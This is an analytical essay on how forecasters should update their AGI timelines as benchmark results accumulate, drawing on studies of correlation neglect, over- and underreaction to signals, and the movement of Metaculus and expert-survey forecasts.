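The formula assumes that all the signals are equally informative, every pair is equally correlated, and the correlation is the same on both views. It is exact for signals that follow bell curves but only approximate for hits and misses. Real questions also come in clusters. If two coding tests are closely correlated with each other but only loosely with a question about robots, adding the robot question would help much more than adding a third coding test.

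Results on different AI benchmarks are closely correlated because the same few models set most of the records. A company that trains a bigger model, or finds a better way to train models to reason, usually improves its scores in mathematics, coding and reading at once. Rival companies buy similar chips and copy each other's methods, so their results aren't independent either. The reported results are also a selected sample, since companies choose which scores to announce and journalists choose which announcements to cover.

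The ρ in the formula is hard to measure because it depends on how closely the surprises on different tests are related, such as how much more likely AI is to beat the long camp's forecast on one test if it has beaten their forecast on another. This differs from the correlation between two benchmarks' scores across models, which is easy to calculate. Estimating ρ would require many forecasts from people with known timelines, on many tests, over several periods of progress.

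### Sixty-five to one, or three to one

The 2022 tournament shows how much the strength of the combined evidence depends on whether the results are independent. The Forecasting Research Institute's figures for the four resolved AI questions gave likelihood ratios of 2.3, 3.5, 2.2 and 3.7 in the experts' favour. If the results are independent, the ratios multiply to about 65, which would raise a 50% belief in the experts' forecasts to 98%. If the four results are effectively one observation, a fair figure is their geometric mean, about 2.8, which would raise the belief to only 74%. With a correlation of 0.5, the four results are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and the combined ratio is about 5.

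The figure of 65 would be right only if success on one question would not have changed the participants' forecasts for the others. If they had learned in 2022 that AI would do far better than expected on MMLU, they would surely have raised their forecasts for MATH. If the experts had gone from 21% to 60% and the superforecasters from 9% to 45% (invented numbers), the MATH result would have contributed a ratio of only 1.3 instead of 2.3. Multiplying the ratios is correct when each probability takes the earlier results into account, but nobody collected forecasts like that.

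The true ratio is probably much closer to 3 than to 65, because the same burst of progress in language models drove all four results. That is still evidence that the experts understood this progress better than the superforecasters did.

The choice between 3 and 65 hardly matters for AGI timelines. The two groups' dates for advanced AI are 2046 and 2060. If we weight those dates by how much we believe each group, the average is late 2049 at odds of 3 to 1 and early 2046 at odds of 65 to 1, so a more than twentyfold difference in the evidence moves the date by three and a half years.

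### People who count the same story twice

Experiments suggest that many people would end up closer to 65. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, studied what people do when several reports share a source. Participants guessed how many items were in an imaginary container and earned more for accurate guesses. Four computers each produced an independent, noisy estimate. One group saw all four estimates. The other saw computer A's estimate and three averages, each of A's estimate and one other computer's.

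Enke and Zimmermann (2013) give an example from an early version of the experiment. The computers' estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0, which average 7.75. People in the second group saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the original estimates by doubling each average and subtracting 12, and the instructions explained how the averages were calculated. Anyone who averaged the four reports would get 9.88, because A's high estimate was included in all of them. The median guess was 7.95 in the first group and 9.2 in the second.

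The main comparison in the published study had 47 people in each group. Enke and Zimmermann scored participants' guesses from 0, for fully correcting for the shared source, to 1, for ignoring it. The median score was 0.68 in the group with the shared source and 0.05 in the other group. Tripling the stakes barely changed the medians (0.65 and 0.02), and people didn't improve over the ten rounds, though they got no feedback between rounds. In a simpler version of the task, the median was 0 even with a shared source, so people can make the correction when the problem is easy enough to see.

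Shared evidence is rarely that easy to see in arguments about AI, because readers don't have a diagram like the one in the experiment, showing who got what information from whom. Lifland, Davidson and Patel all shortened their timelines in November 2026 partly because of METR's finding about Anthropic. A reader who learns that these three well-informed people changed their minds may count that as three pieces of evidence in addition to METR's own report.

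People also misjudge single observations. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths. Participants treated very weak signals as about twice as strong as they were, and strong signals as weaker than they were. The switch from overestimating to underestimating came at a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. On the study's fitted curve, people would treat a ratio of 1.14 as about 1.2, and a ratio of 20 as only about 8.

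In another part of the study, participants reacted too little to the number of signals they received. So a person could overreact to each new benchmark score and still underestimate the combined evidence from five years of scores. Correlation neglect has the opposite effect, and we can't tell from these experiments which mistake is larger in AGI forecasts.

### The case for a large update

Someone with a short timeline can argue that the evidence has already added up, and that long-timeline forecasters have been slow to accept it. Since 2021, most of the big surprises about AI's abilities have been toward faster progress. This is true of the tournament's four AI results, Barnett and Besiroglu's mathematics milestones, Cotra's 2026 forecast for time horizons and the Millennium Prize solution.

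If a forecaster's medians are sound, about half of results should land above them. The experts' probabilities imply that all four tournament results were above their medians. With sound medians and independent questions, the chance of that would be one in 16. When results keep landing above a forecaster's medians, the natural conclusion is that the forecaster underestimates the pace of AI progress in general.

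Mark Xu's 2021 essay *Strong Evidence is Common* argues more generally that everyday observations can be very strong evidence. When a stranger says "I'm Mark Xu", the listener's odds that this is his name rise from perhaps one in a million to 20 to 1 or better, which takes a likelihood ratio of at least 20 million. Xu suspects that people who apply Bayes' rule explicitly end up with beliefs that are too middling. On this view, a forecaster who gives every AI result a ratio like 1.14 may be understating the evidence by splitting it into small pieces.

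The argument is therefore strongest when the results are considered together. Suppose that in 2022 the short camp had given a 10% chance, and the long camp a 1% chance, that by the end of 2026 AI would do week-long programming tasks, prove the Riemann hypothesis and speed up its own development. The likelihood ratio would be 10, and a person who gave the short view a 20% chance should now give it 71%. Dependence between the three results doesn't weaken this calculation, because they count as a single observation.

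### Three replies

The people who replied to Xu saw that dependence between observations is a problem. Satvik Beri, a data scientist, agreed that rounding evidence down to reasonable-looking odds makes people underconfident, but thought that people become overconfident by adding up many small pieces of information and ignoring the correlations between them.

Marcello Herreshoff argued that very strong evidence more often makes an unlikely idea worth considering than decides between ideas that already are. If one person in a thousand is an identity thief with a perfect forgery, then checking a stranger's driving licence, however many times, can't make anyone more than 99.9% sure of the stranger's name. Herreshoff's argument seems to fit AGI timelines well. The progress of the past five years has made it hard to dismiss AGI within a decade, but it may be much less useful for choosing between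 2030 and 2050.

A second reply is that people remember the hits and forget the misses. Suppose the long view is exactly right about ten independent 80-and-70 questions, so AI hits seven and misses three. The full record gives a likelihood ratio of 0.75, favouring the long view. A person who hears only about the seven hits would calculate a ratio of 2.5 in favour of the short view. In the experiments reported in *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), some participants corrected fully for information they hadn't seen, but many formed exactly the beliefs they would have held if it didn't exist.

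Many predictions have missed. Barnett's dishwashing robot hadn't arrived by the end of 2025, and AI progressed more slowly that year than in *AI 2027*. The AI Futures Project found both kinds of result at a single company. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario, while its valuation, which had risen from $300 billion to $500 billion by October 2025, was behind.

Whether a forecast counts as a miss can also depend on the baseline. METR's 80% time horizon for coding was growing at 1.04 times the pace implied by the AI Futures Project's model from April 2025, but at only 0.66 times the pace shown in the project's original graph, which contained an error.

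Not all recent surprises have been upward. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that forecasters in the survey about 2025 were about right on benchmarks overall but overestimated how much the public would care about AI. Epoch AI describes these forecasters as mostly junior people with fairly short timelines, so long-timeline forecasters may well have been more surprised. Still, the survey shows that a long run of upward surprises can end once people have adjusted to it.

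The third reply is that surprising benchmark results may not imply anything surprising about AGI. Someone can have a long timeline because they expect slow progress everywhere, or because they expect AI to do very well on tests and then struggle with everything else. The table uses invented numbers to show how someone who took both possibilities seriously in 2022 would change their views.

| View in 2022 | Belief before | Chance of the test results since then | Belief after |
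|---|---|---|---|
| Short timeline | 20% | 20% | 46.5% |
| Long timeline, slow progress everywhere | 60% | 1% | 7% |
| Long timeline, fast progress on tests only | 20% | 20% | 46.5% |

This person should have shortened their timeline a lot, as Barnett, Christiano and many others did. The results have nearly ruled out the second row. But they don't separate the first row from the third, and more results of the same kind won't either, so no number of further records could raise this person's probability of a short timeline above 50%.

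I think this is the best answer to the case for a large update, because it accepts most of it.

It also creates a problem for people with long timelines. Anyone who held the second view in 2022 and holds the third now has changed their mind about AI, even if their median date has hardly moved. They should be less confident in the new view than if they had predicted the results.

### An illustrative ledger

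The table below lists eight observations from the cases and groups them by shared cause. Each ratio is the probability of the observation under a short timeline divided by its probability under a long one, using timelines people might have held in late 2022. A ratio above 1 favours the short timeline. The ranges are illustrative guesses, since nobody recorded the probabilities needed to calculate them.

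| Shared cause | Observation | Ratio on its own | Ratio for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better language models | AI beat most forecasts on MATH, MMLU and the Olympiad | 1.2–3 | 1.2–4 |
| | The best time horizon reached about a working week | 1.2–3 | |
| | AI solved Navier–Stokes and proved the Riemann hypothesis | 1–3 | |
| AI speeding up AI research | METR found that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed | 1.1–3 | 1.1–3 |
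| Use in ordinary work | AI companies earned about twice the revenue forecast for 2025 | 1.1–1.5 | 0.7–1.1 |
| | None of six leading models met Epoch AI's standard for an employee | 0.6–0.9 | |
| | American productivity rose only 2.1% in a year | 0.9–1 | |
| Passing time | Four years went by without AGI | 0.7–0.9 | 0.7–0.9 |

The upper limit of 4 for language models is the most that test results could provide in the three-view example. The mathematics range starts at 1 because a long-timeline forecaster could have thought that proofs were unusually well suited to computers. The lower figure for passing time comes from the earlier yearly chances of 10% and 2%.

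Multiplying the midpoints of the groups' ranges (on a logarithmic scale) gives a ratio of about 2.8. A person who gave the short view a 20% chance in 2022 would now give it 41%. Multiplying the ratios for all eight observations as if they were independent gives about 8, which would raise the same person's estimate to 67%. Even 2.8 may be too high, because METR's finding depends partly on the same improvements in language models as the first group.

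The person's probability would fall to 14% if every group were at the bottom of its range and rise to 75% if every group were at the top. The language-model group matters most. Moving it from 1.2 to 4 while the others stay in the middle raises the probability from 28% to 56%. To narrow that range, we would need to know what people with long timelines expected of language models in 2022, but few of them wrote it down.

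## How fast an AGI forecast should move

The forecaster in the ledger went from 20% to 41% in four years. We can't check directly whether that was the right amount, but a forecast's history gives some evidence of whether the forecaster overreacts or underreacts to news.

### Movement and uncertainty

A rational forecaster's changes of mind should, on average, match how much they learn. Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that works even if we don't know how much each piece of news should have mattered. They measure the uncertainty of a forecast p as p × (1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in the forecast. For anyone who follows Bayes' rule:

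expected movement = expected fall in uncertainty

When a forecast changes from probability p to q, its movement is (q − p)² and its uncertainty goes from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q). The movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1) × (p − q). By conservation of expected evidence, q equals p on average, so the movement equals the fall in uncertainty on average.

Augenblick and Rabin give the example of someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the chance of two heads. The forecast starts at 25%. If the first toss is tails, it drops to zero, a movement of 1/16. If the first toss is heads, it rises to 50% and then goes to 0% or 100%, a total movement of 5/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the starting uncertainty of 0.25 × 0.75.

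Now take someone who gives a 40% chance to AGI within ten years. Their uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24, and in ten years it will be zero, assuming that people can agree on whether AGI has arrived. They should therefore expect a total squared movement of 0.24. How much they should move each year depends on when the information comes:

| When the uncertainty goes | Typical change per year, years 1–5 | Typical change per year, years 6–10 |
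|---|---|---|
| Evenly over ten years | 15 points | 15 points |
| A tenth in the first five years, the rest later | 7 points | 21 points |

The second row looks closer to the truth if near-term progress barely separates the two camps. In the survey about AI progress in 2025, Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast the year's progress about as well as people who expected it later, so the results gave little reason to favor either group. Someone evenly split between the camps would lose only 1.3% of their uncertainty by learning the answer to the earlier benchmark question, to which the camps gave 80% and 70%.

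However, the arrival of AGI would also remove all the uncertainty at once. A 6% chance of AGI in the first five years would account for nearly all of the tenth in the second row. That row therefore applies only to someone who thinks AGI is quite possible within ten years but very unlikely within five.

The typical changes in the table are root-mean-square averages, which a few big changes can dominate. Suppose the 40% forecast comes from a constant chance of AGI of about 5% a year. After a year without AGI, the forecast for the original deadline falls by 3 points, to 37%. If AGI arrives that year, the forecast rises by 60 points, to 100%. That possible rise accounts for most of the average, so a forecaster with this view would move by much less than 15 points in nearly every year.

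### Swinging too much and never moving

The test rules out frequent large swings. Suppose someone raises their forecast by 20 points at each of two big model releases a year, and lowers it by the same amount each time the excitement fades. Their movement would reach 0.24, the total they should expect, in 18 months. Over ten years it would reach 1.6, almost seven times that total.

Never updating a forecast is also a mistake. Someone who gives a 40% chance of AGI by 2036 and still says 40% in 2035 is treating nine years of news, including the absence of AGI, as uninformative. This mistake is easy to miss when someone always gives 40% to AGI within "the next ten years", because the deadline moves back each year.

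A single forecaster's record can suggest one of these faults but rarely prove it. Augenblick and Rabin's formula implies that a rational forecast starting at 40% has at most a 5% chance of a total movement above 2.64, 11 times the expected amount. They think the true limit is lower, perhaps half as high. A forecaster who moves 20 points at every release could be rational and unlucky, though this is unlikely.

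Too little movement is even harder to prove. With the constant yearly chance, there is a 60% chance that a decade passes without AGI, which would produce total movement of only 0.016, about 7% of the expected amount. Augenblick and Rabin recommend their main statistical test only for records with total movement of at least 3. That would take about 13 separate questions that started at 40%. A hundred people forecasting AGI don't provide a hundred separate records, since they are all forecasting the same event.

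The data are much better for questions that resolve sooner. Augenblick and Rabin studied 3,408 volunteers who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the volunteers moved their forecasts 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so again in the second. The same excess in the AGI example would raise the typical yearly change from 15 points to 17, which nobody would notice in one person's record.

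### Strong reactions to weak news

People seem to overreact mainly to weak news. Augenblick and colleagues tested this with the 500 people and 16 signal strengths mentioned earlier. A computer picked a green or a purple deck with equal probability and showed the participant one card from it. One deck had more spades and the other had more diamonds, and the participant estimated the chance that the card came from each. The decks had 337 or 1,665 cards, so the exact answer was hard to work out. Participants overreacted when the more common suit made up less than roughly 60% of a deck and underreacted when it made up more.

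Earlier experiments of this kind had mostly found underreaction. But in the 21 papers one survey covered, no single signal was weaker than 60%, so researchers had hardly tested the weaker signals that people overreact to.

Augenblick and colleagues explain that people usually know which way a piece of news points but only roughly how strong it is, so they react moderately either way. They found the same pattern among 500 basketball fans, who overreacted to a basket in the first quarter of a game and underreacted to one in the fourth. They also found it in about 20 years of prices for options on the American stock market. When an option had months to run, the probabilities implied by its price went back and forth without becoming much more certain. In its last two weeks, those probabilities moved by about the right amount or too little.

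AI news fits this explanation. A new record clearly points towards shorter timelines, but hardly anyone knows by how much, and the answer may be decades away. If people respond to AI news as the curve fitted to the card experiment predicts, someone who thinks the two camps equally likely to be right would show about 40% more squared movement than they should on the 80-and-70 benchmark question. We might therefore expect AGI forecasts to move too much now, and too little if decisive evidence ever appears.

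Nobody has tested AGI forecasts for this. Augenblick and colleagues say their theory may fail when people ignore very weak news, as some people with long timelines may well do.

### Moving before the evidence arrives

Someone who expects to be more convinced later should usually be more convinced now. In *Predictable updating about AI risk*, Joe Carlsmith describes failing to do this himself. In 2021 he gave AI catastrophe by 2070 a 5% chance and the necessary kind of advanced AI a 65% chance, which implies a risk of about 8% if such AI existed. When he imagined facing machines that were better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he realised he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk would warrant, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

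The same check works for timelines. Suppose someone thinks there is a 15% chance of AGI by 2036. They also think there is an 80% chance that AI will be running month-long office projects by 2028, and that seeing it do so would raise their AGI forecast to 40%. Then their forecast today should be at least 0.8 × 40%, or 32%. Either 15% is too low, or they are wrong about how likely those projects are or how much seeing them would change their forecast.

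Which of these to change is a matter of judgement. Carlsmith usually trusts his future self, who will have seen more, except when he knows that being close to something will distort his view. For example, a nervous flyer shouldn't raise their estimate of the chance of a crash because they expect to be terrified on the plane.

A rational forecast can still be likely to rise, just as a forecast that something will happen by a fixed date is likely to fall a little each year that it doesn't happen. In another of Carlsmith's examples, a boat is heading down a river. There is an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead, and one waterfall in ten is deadly, so the passengers have an 8% chance of dying. If the river is safe, there will be a sign a mile ahead. There is an 80% chance that they will see no sign and their estimate will rise to 10%, and a 20% chance that they will see one and it will drop to zero,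 so the average stays at 8%.

Predictable reversals are harder to defend. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay calculated that a rational forecast has less than a 0.5% chance of going from 20% to 30% and back ten times in a row, because each rise is at most two-thirds likely and each fall at most seven-eighths likely. Anyone who knows they feel optimistic after each product launch and sceptical a month later should probably settle on a forecast in between.

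### Dramatic events

People tend to change their forecasts most after dramatic news, such as a famous proof or an alarming report. In *Against Learning From Dramatic Events* (2024), Scott Alexander argues that they should usually change them only a little, because they should already have allowed for such events. Using the debate over whether COVID leaked from a laboratory as an example, he imagines someone evenly split between two theories, one putting the chance of a laboratory-caused pandemic at 33% per decade and the other at 10%. Their overall estimate is about 21%. If they learn that COVID came from a laboratory, their estimate should rise to 27.5%, and if they learn that it didn't, their estimate should fall to about 20%. Someone who would ban dangerous virus research at 27.5% should probably ban it at 20% too.

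Alexander also warns against drawing a large lesson from each event in turn. After the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, people told the effective altruism movement to confront dishonest chief executives early. After OpenAI's board tried to dismiss Sam Altman, they told it not to accuse a chief executive without firm proof. Someone who took each lesson to its extreme would have swapped one mistake for the other. AI forecasters who shorten their timelines after an impressive launch and lengthen them after a disappointing one risk doing the same.

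Alexander accepts that a dramatic event can show that a forecaster's whole model was wrong. His list of exceptions includes events that reveal a deeper flaw in a model and events that seemed almost impossible. Suppose a forecaster is 95% sure of their own model of AI and gives 5% to a rival. Then an event happens that had a 1% chance under their model and a 50% chance under the rival. Their confidence in their own model should fall from 95% to 28%. If the event had a 20% chance under their model, their confidence should fall only to 88%.

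So a dramatic event should move a forecast far only if the forecaster had thought it unlikely. Patel's change of mind after the mathematics results could be an overreaction or a sensible response to a failed model, depending on what he would have predicted about AI and famous conjectures. Someone who already expected AI to excel at proofs has no such reason to change their forecast much.

### What published forecasts have done

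Published AGI forecasts usually give a date, which makes the test harder to use. Augenblick and Rabin show that we can't call any amount of movement in an expected value suspicious without knowing how uncertain the forecaster was. For an average date, the expected squared movement equals the expected fall in the variance, but forecasters mostly publish medians. In one reading, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) had 1.7% of its probability after 2199. That tail alone makes the variance so large that a shift of several years looks trivial.

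Median forecasts also tend to move later as years pass without AGI. If AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year, the median wait stays the same, so each year without AGI should move the median date a year later.

The table shows three series of median forecasts. To count as "general AI" on Metaculus, a system has to pass a long Turing test and assemble a model car, among other things. The AI researchers surveyed estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people.

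| Forecast | Median date, with the date of the forecast in brackets | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI | April 2030 (February 2025), June 2033 (October 2025), April 2033 (February 2026), September 2032 (March 2026), November 2030 (mid-2026) | Reversal |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | December 2026 (December 2024), September 2027 (mid-2026) | Drift |
| Expert Survey on Progress in AI | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) | Almost still, then a jump |

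Metaculus's general AI forecast moved more than three years later in eight months, far more than the passage of time alone could explain. In late October 2025 the forecast was June 2033. Copies saved by Longterm Wiki show it starting to move earlier again in February and March, and by mid-2026 it was November 2030, with a quarter of the probability before late March 2028 and a quarter after October 2036.

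To apply the test, we convert these dates into probabilities. In February 2025 the forecast gave a 50% chance of general AI by April 2030. For the October 2025 and mid-2026 forecasts, linear interpolation between the published quartiles gives chances of about 33% and 44% by the same deadline. The squared changes add up to 0.041, while the uncertainty fell by only 0.004. Overreaction to weak news would produce this kind of record.

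It isn't proof, though. If information had arrived evenly until April 2030, we would have expected a movement of about 0.07 over the same months, so the size of the movement was unremarkable. The crowd had also grown from about 1,500 people to 1,900, and newcomers can move a median without anyone changing their mind. The *AI 2027* forecasts also moved later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, which suggests that both were responding to the same news, but may also mean that forecasters copy each other.

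The median forecast on Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, was two years away in December 2024. About a year and a half later, the median date had slipped by nine months, roughly what we would expect when an event hasn't happened yet. Earlier, the same forecast had jumped from October 2042 to January 2026 in about a year, according to The Decoder. If the crowd had put the chance of such a system by January 2026 at 15% before the jump, it could consistently have given at most a 30% chance that this estimate would ever reach 50%. Either the news that year was extraordinary or the old forecast was poor.

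The researchers' survey forecasts look more like underreaction. The median forecast hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, even though language models learned to write fluent text in that time. It then moved 13 years closer over the next year, which included ChatGPT's release. The surveys mostly reached different people, so some of the jump may have come from a change in who replied.

None of these series clearly shows the most reassuring pattern, in which small, steady steps gradually make a forecast more certain. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel comes closest, on a related question about AI's effect on society. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026, 74% of the panel's experts were within one point of their forecast from the first survey, 15% had gone up by more than that, and 11% had gone down by more. Yet the share whose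 most likely answer was "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%, since even small changes in people's probabilities can change which answer many of them consider most likely.

The panel's median date for AGI was 2050. According to Lee (2026) in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, the panel defined AGI as AI that beats the top 10% of experts at 90% of non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of a person. Lee contrasts this with the *State of AI Report* of October 2026, which predicted "AGI 2027" without defining AGI or giving a probability. No one can say how far such a forecast should move, or even whether it has come true.

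Forecasters who keep erring in the same direction should correct for it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters had underestimated progress the most, while AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had underestimated progress too. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded researchers' predictions for 32 milestones in an earlier survey and judged them about right overall. A forecaster would therefore do better to correct for their own past errors than for other people's.

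### Choosing a plan before the answer is known

People have to choose careers, research projects and laws while their AGI forecasts are still near 50%. If those forecasts will move slowly, the best choice is often a plan that works reasonably well on either timeline. Suppose a plan built for AGI within ten years is worth 10 if AGI arrives by then and 0 if it doesn't, a plan built for a longer wait is worth 0 if AGI arrives by then and 10 if it doesn't, and a mixed plan is worth 7 either way. At a 40% chance of AGI within ten years, the three plans are worth 4, 6 and 7 on average. The mixed plan is best at any probability between 30% and 70%. A forecast that starts at 40% and typically moves 7 percentage points a year would usually still be in that range after two years.

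Waiting allows a decision to use better information, but this helps only if the information could change the decision. If next year's news will move the forecast to either 33% or 47%, the mixed plan is best in both cases and waiting gains nothing. If the news will move it to either 25% or 55%, the long-wait plan would be better at 25%, and waiting is worth an average of 0.25, minus any loss from the delay.

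Waiting makes most sense when a choice is hard to undo and postponing it does little harm. Someone tempted to spend their pension because they expect AGI to make savings pointless soon can easily wait a year. A government that needs five years to train AI inspectors has less room to delay, because AGI might come in six years.

People can also have a good reason to change their plans faster than their forecasts. Alexander points out that a dramatic event can let people act together, because everyone suddenly knows that everyone else is paying attention. A legislator whose timeline barely moved after the Riemann proof could still sensibly have introduced a bill that week if colleagues were finally willing to read it.
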